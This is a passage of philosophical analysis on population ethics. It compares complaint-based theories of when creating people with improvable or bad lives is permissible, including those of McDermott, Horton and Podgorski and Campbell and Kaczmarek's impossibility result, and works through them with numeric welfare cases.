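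In Pummer's theory, the happiness in a possible person's life gives us a permitting reason to create them. Any suffering in it gives us a requiring reason not to, even if the life is good overall, as it would be with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Nearly every life contains some suffering, so without the permitting reason it would be wrong to create almost anyone.

If Bob's life at 50 contains no suffering, then on Pummer's theory the agent has no requiring reason to prefer having no child (option 1). Anne's loss rules out preferring option 3, so option 2 is permissible. If Bob's life instead contains 55 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, the suffering is a reason to prefer option 1, and his happiness must be enough to defeat that reason, as it presumably is. Putting Carl in option 3 changes little, because on this view the agent has a requiring reason to prefer Carl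 only if his life would contain less suffering than Bob's, and Anne's loss would outweigh that reason.

Adding permitting reasons to the wide-scope requirement is harder, because that requirement counts Bob's shortfall against creating him even if he never suffers. In the test case, a permitting reason based on 50 units of happiness can probably defeat a requiring reason based on a shortfall of 10. But if ruining Anne would have put Bob at 1,000, the shortfall would be 950, and his happiness might not be enough. Whether we may create him would then depend on the size of a gain that nobody may give him. We could instead stipulate that a life worth living always provides a permitting reason strong enough to defeat the requiring reason when the alternative is no child. Creating Amy at 1 would still be wrong, because she would be happier at 100, so her happiness at 1 doesn't permit the agent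 to reject that alternative.

Thomas formulates the asymmetry as the absence of a requirement to create good lives, which is compatible with happiness giving a permitting reason. He proposes "supervenience principles" that reduce choices affecting many people to choices affecting one. How a theory recombines the individual cases matters here. If we consider Bob alone, his possible levels are —, 50 and 60, and creating him at 50 looks wrong for the same reason as creating Amy at 1. Only Anne's levels of 100, 100 and 0 show why the agent may not give him 60. Thomas's principle about straight choices implies that option 2 is permissible, since it is permissible against each of the others, whether the child at 60 is Bob or Carl. That principle does not depend on whether Bob's happiness gives the agent a permitting reason.

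## Theories built to permit improvable good lives

Thomas's principle about straight choices gives the right verdict on Bob, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Bob's complaint that he could have been better off. Michael McDermott, Joe Horton and Abelard Podgorski have each built a theory to explain this. All three theories keep the idea that an act is wrong only if someone can complain about it, but each sets a different test for which complaints succeed.

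### McDermott: comparing total harm

*Harms and objections* presents McDermott's theory as a way to keep the asymmetry without improvable life avoidance. As Campbell and Kaczmarek state the rule, a person can reasonably object to an option if she exists under it and some alternative would both be better for her and do less total harm. An option is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it.

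Ross's case has three options: (1) Anne exists alone at 1, (2) Anne and Bob both exist at 10, or (3) Anne exists at −2000 and Bob at 1000. The total harms are 9, 990 and 2010, respectively. Bob would prefer option 3 to option 2, but option 3 does more harm, so he has no reasonable objection to option 2. Anne can't do better than option 2, so the theory permits it.

Unfortunately, the theory also permits option 1, as Thomas pointed out. Bob's shortfall of 990, measured against a life that is out of reach, no longer counts decisively against creating him, but it makes option 2 more harmful than option 1. Anne's objection to option 1 therefore fails, even though she would be better off in option 2.

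What Anne can demand therefore depends on how well off Bob would be in option 3, which nobody may choose. If Bob would be at 18, option 2 does 8 units of harm and the theory forbids leaving Anne at 1. If he would be at 19, options 1 and 2 tie at 9 units of harm and the theory permits leaving her at 1.

The original problem returns if Bob's welfare in option 3 is raised to, say, 3000, so that the total harms in the three options are 9, 2990 and 2010. Bob can now object to option 2, because option 3 is better for him and does less harm. Anne can object to option 3 by pointing to option 1. Nobody can object to option 1, so the theory requires the agent to leave Anne at 1 and Bob uncreated. Under the rule as Campbell and Kaczmarek state it, McDermott's theory avoids this result in Ross's case only if Anne's loss in option 3 is at least as large as Bob's gain, although they say the theory never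 requires such a choice.

McDermott could reply that this version is harder than Ross's because option 2 no longer wins every pairwise choice. Harm minimization favours option 3 when the only alternative is option 2. But that is a poor reason to require option 1, which is worse for Anne than option 2 and better for nobody.

### Horton: objections to objections

Horton's theory, from 2021, also permits an act only if nobody can reasonably object to it, but a reasonable objection has to pass more tests. The objector must exist and must not have consented to the act. There must also be an alternative that meets four conditions:

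1. It is better for the objector.
2. It gives a greater sum of well-being to the people who exist under the chosen act, counting 0 for anyone it leaves uncreated.
3. The people who exist under the alternative have a greater sum of well-being than the people who exist under the chosen act.
4. Nobody can reasonably object to the alternative. (Horton adds an exception for cases in which two objections depend on each other.)

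The third condition is easy to misread. Thornley first took it to compare the two acts only by how well they treat the people who exist under the alternative. Suppose Amy is at 100 either way, and the agent can add a crowd of people at −500. On that reading, nobody in the crowd could reasonably object, because Amy is equally well off without them. Horton told Thornley that the comparison should include everyone who exists under the chosen act, which allows the crowd to object.

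In Ross's case, Horton's theory permits only option 2. Bob can't object to option 2, because option 3 would lower the sum for Anne and Bob from 20 to −1000. Anne can object to option 1, because option 2 is better for her, has a higher sum and gives no one a reasonable objection. She can object to option 3 on the same grounds. The theory avoids the backfiring objection on Bob's behalf without leaving Anne at 1.

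Thornley tests the theory with a choice in which Amy and Bobby may or may not exist:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | — |
| Option 2 | 49 | 49 |
| Option 3 | — | 100 |

Bobby can object to option 2 because option 3 is better for him, it raises the sum for Amy and Bobby from 98 to 100 even if Amy counts as 0, and nobody can object to it. Amy would prefer option 2 to option 1, but her objection to option 1 fails the fourth condition because Bobby can object to option 2. Horton's theory therefore permits creating Amy alone at 1 and forbids creating both at 49. Thornley finds this very hard to accept, since option 2 gives Amy a far better life and gives Bobby a life as good as hers.

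A small change reverses the verdicts. If Amy and Bobby would each be at 50 in option 2, the sums in options 2 and 3 tie at 100 and Bobby's objection fails. Amy's objection to option 1 then succeeds, so the theory forbids option 1 and permits option 2.

Horton accepts verdicts of this kind and has a reason for permitting option 1. In a 2024 version of their paper, Campbell and Kaczmarek discuss a similar case of Horton's, with levels of 2 in place of 49. Horton's theory permits creating either child when the choice is only between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100. Suppose that adding the forbidden middle option made it obligatory to create Bobby alone, because that is the only option that harms nobody. The agent would then have to leave Amy out of existence because of an improvement that nobody may give her, which is the kind of result Horton set out to avoid.

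Campbell and Kaczmarek think one could treat the case as an exception. If the agent must create someone with a good life, perhaps it should be the person who would have no complaint.

Horton's reply explains why Amy's objection to option 1 should fail if Bobby's objection to option 2 succeeds, but it doesn't show that Bobby's objection should succeed. Horton relies on the earlier case for that, in which Amy could have been at 100 instead of 1. Thornley considers a version closer to the new case, in which the agent can create nobody, Amy at 99 or Amy at 100. Perhaps creating her at 99 is slightly wrong. But in that version nobody loses anything if Amy gets the better life, whereas Bobby can have his extra 51 only if Amy, who would have been at 49, never exists.

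### Podgorski: a tournament with answers

Podgorski's theory, published in 2023, compares options two at a time. If a person exists under both options, she has a complaint against the one that is worse for her, and the complaint's strength equals the difference in her well-being. If she exists under only one and her life there is bad, she has a complaint against that option. If her life there is good, it provides an "answer" to other people's complaints against that option, and the answer's strength equals her level of well-being.

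To compare two options, we subtract the answers for each option from the complaints against it, stopping at zero. The option with the smaller remainder defeats the other. A defeated option is wrong only if some rival "covers" it, meaning that the rival defeats both that option and everything that option defeats.

In Ross's case, option 2 defeats option 1 because, when the two are compared, Anne has a complaint of 9 against option 1 and nobody has a complaint against option 2. Option 2 also defeats option 3, since the complaint against option 2 is 990 and the complaint against option 3 is 2010. Option 1 defeats option 3 too, because Bob's life at 1000 offsets only about half of Anne's complaint of 2001. Option 2 therefore covers both rivals and is the only permissible option.

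Podgorski's theory also reverses Horton's verdict on Amy and Bobby at 49. Bobby has a complaint of 51 against creating both (option 2), and Amy's good life offsets 49 of it. The remaining 2 units are enough for option 3 to defeat option 2. But option 3 does not cover option 2, because option 2 defeats option 1 (creating Amy alone at 1) and option 3 does not. Creating both is therefore permissible, and creating Amy alone at 1 is not.

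Thornley's objection to Podgorski uses a different choice:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | — |
| Option 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Option 3 | — | 1 |

When only options 1 and 2 are available, the theory requires option 1, because Amy has a complaint of 100 against option 2 and Bobby's life offsets only 2 of it. Adding option 3 makes option 2 permissible. Option 2 defeats option 3 because Bobby is slightly better off in option 2. Option 1 does not defeat option 3, because the two create different people with good lives and no one has a complaint when they are compared. So option 1 still defeats option 2 but no longer covers it, since covering it would require defeating option 3 as well.

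Thornley calls this the problem of impairable-life acceptance, since the agent is permitted to reduce Amy's wonderful life to a neutral one only because Bobby's mediocre life could have been slightly worse. To make the case vivid, Thornley suggests imagining that Amy's two possible lives are the same, except that one ends with enough torture to bring her welfare down to 0.

The theory guards against a related problem, since adding an option that turns out to be wrong can never make a permissible option wrong. As Podgorski puts it, "losers cannot dislodge winners." This protects Bob in Ross's case. But Thornley's case shows that adding an option that turns out to be wrong can still make permissible another option that would otherwise be wrong.

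The theories give these verdicts on the cases so far:

| Permissible options | Ross's case | Ross's case with Bob at 3000 in option 3 | Amy and Bobby at 49 | Amy at 100, or at 0 with Bobby at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDermott | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Horton | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Podgorski | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

One could repair Podgorski's theory by adding a reason to create the better-off of two different children. Option 1 would then defeat option 3 in Thornley's last case and cover both of its rivals. In their 2024 version, Campbell and Kaczmarek suggest this repair but argue that a deeper problem would remain. Suppose Anne will exist whatever the agent does. The agent can leave her at 0 and create nobody, put her at 1001 and create Bob at −1000, or leave her at 0 and create Bob at 1000. The theory permits creating Bob at −1000. Creating him at 1000 defeats that option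 but does not cover it, because it does not defeat creating nobody. The verdict is the same however far we scale up these numbers, so there is no limit to the misery the agent may create for Bob when he could have had a splendid life. The repair doesn't help, because the agent never has to choose between different possible children.

### The impossibility result

Campbell and Kaczmarek's 2026 paper argues that no theory of this general kind can avoid all such problems. Their result covers every theory that accepts Harmless Permission, the principle that an option is permissible if it does no comparative or existential harm. They apply it only where nothing matters except who exists and how well off they are, and where the agent is not choosing between different possible children. The key case involves Ella, who exists whatever happens, and a group of *n* other people:

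| | Ella | *n* others |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | — |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1000 each |

Option 1 looks wrong because the only person who exists has a bad life, when she and everyone else could have had good ones. Campbell and Kaczmarek's principle Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition forbids it. Under this principle, an option is wrong if everyone in it has a bad life and an alternative would make them all better off while adding more people, with everyone at the same positive level.

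They use Limit Permissible Harm against option 2. The proof needs a version with two fixed numbers, *i* and *j*, such that in any choice an option is wrong if, compared with every alternative, it harms more than *i* more people and harms each of them by more than *j* more. The published wording lets *i* and *j* vary with the set of options, which makes the principle empty, since one could always choose numbers too large for any option in the set to exceed.

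The 1000 in the table stands for any sufficiently high level, *L*. Option 2 harms *n* people by *L* − 1 each, while options 1 and 3 harm only Ella, by 10 and 11. Option 2 is therefore wrong if *n* − 1 > *i* and *L* − 12 > *j*. For example, if *i* is 100 and *j* is 5000, option 2 is wrong if 102 other people could have been at level 5013.

For option 3, the argument shows only that it is not required. If options 1 and 3 were the only ones, option 1 would harm nobody, since Ella would be at −10 under option 3. Harmless Permission then implies that option 1 is permissible.

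Less-Improvable Life Acceptance extends this conclusion to the choice among all three options. Suppose option A harms at most one person, that person is worse off under option B, and B is not required when A and B are the only options. Then B is not required in any larger choice where A still harms at most that person and B is still worse for her. (The published wording has the person worse off under A, but the proof and the paper's explanation depend on her being worse off under B.) When all three options are available, option 1 harms only Ella, and option 3 is worse for her, so adding option 2 cannot make option 3 required.

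But if options 1 and 2 are wrong and at least one option is permissible, option 3 is the only permissible option, which is what "required" means. The principles therefore contradict one another. The argument also assumes that every option is either permissible or wrong and that this case is not a moral dilemma, a choice in which every option is wrong.

### What to give up

A defender of Harmless Permission could call the case a dilemma. Campbell and Kaczmarek consider this the least promising reply. They say that in a genuine dilemma none of the conflicting requirements overrides the others, but here the strongest reason seems to be the one against option 1. This argument isn't conclusive, because one option can be the worst even if no other is permissible. They argue more convincingly that, apart from the wish to escape the contradiction, there is no evident reason to think that an agent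 in this position must do wrong.

McDermott's and Horton's theories violate the ban on option 1. Horton's permits options 1 and 3, while McDermott's requires option 1, because the total harms of the three options are 10, 999*n* and 11. Some other theories also reject the ban. Under critical-level utilitarianism, a life adds value only to the extent that it exceeds some positive level. If that level is 5 and there are three other people, option 1 has a value of −14 and option 2 a value of −16, so an agent choosing between those two should leave Ella at −9. Critics usually count such results among the theory's worst features.

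Thomas's own theory gives up Less-Improvable Life Acceptance. It forbids an option if the agent ought to choose some alternative over it when only those two are available. The agent ought to choose option 2 over option 1 for Ella's sake, and option 3 over option 2 for the others' sake. The agent need not choose option 1 over option 3, because the others' good lives justify the 1 unit of harm to Ella. The theory therefore permits only option 3, which puts Ella at −10, even though it forbids option 1 because −9 is too low for her.

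One could defend this verdict by letting permitting reasons create requirements indirectly. Options 1 and 3 both harm Ella, but only option 3 creates happy people, whose lives might cancel the reason against that option and so make it obligatory. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply with a case in which Georgia can be at 100 with nobody else, at 101 with Hank at −1000, or at 100 with Irving at 1000. The first and third options each leave Georgia 1 short of her best level, but in the third Irving's happiness would cancel that shortfall. The agent would then have to create Irving instead of nobody, although Georgia is equally well off either way. The asymmetry rules out this kind of requirement. Restricting the asymmetry to choices with two options would avoid the contradiction, but it is hard to see why Hank's possible misery should oblige anyone to create Irving.

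Campbell and Kaczmarek think rejecting Limit Permissible Harm is less bad than rejecting any of the other principles. Podgorski's theory rejects it and permits option 2 no matter how many people fall short or by how much. Michael Otsuka has suggested a stronger view, which gives people who exist anyway absolute priority over the shortfalls of added people with good lives. But suppose Josie can be at 100 alone, at 101 with others at 1, or at 99 with the others also at 99. Absolute priority requires putting Josie at 101, which leaves the others with lives barely worth living, however many of them there are, so that Josie can have 2 more units than in the third option. Campbell and Kaczmarek find this wrong even if there is only one other person.

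Ross's case suggests a less sweeping reason for rejecting Limit Permissible Harm. If putting Ella at −10 is wrong, as ruining Anne was, then perhaps the others' shortfalls should count no more than Bob's did, and option 2 is permissible. But this is much harder to believe about Ella than about Anne. The same people exist in options 2 and 3, and moving from option 2 to option 3 lowers Ella from 1 to −10 while raising everyone else from 1 to 1000. Ella's loss may have extra weight because it turns her life from barely good to bad. But anyone who rejects the principle on this ground must hold that sparing her that loss matters more than giving a million people splendid lives instead of lives barely worth living.
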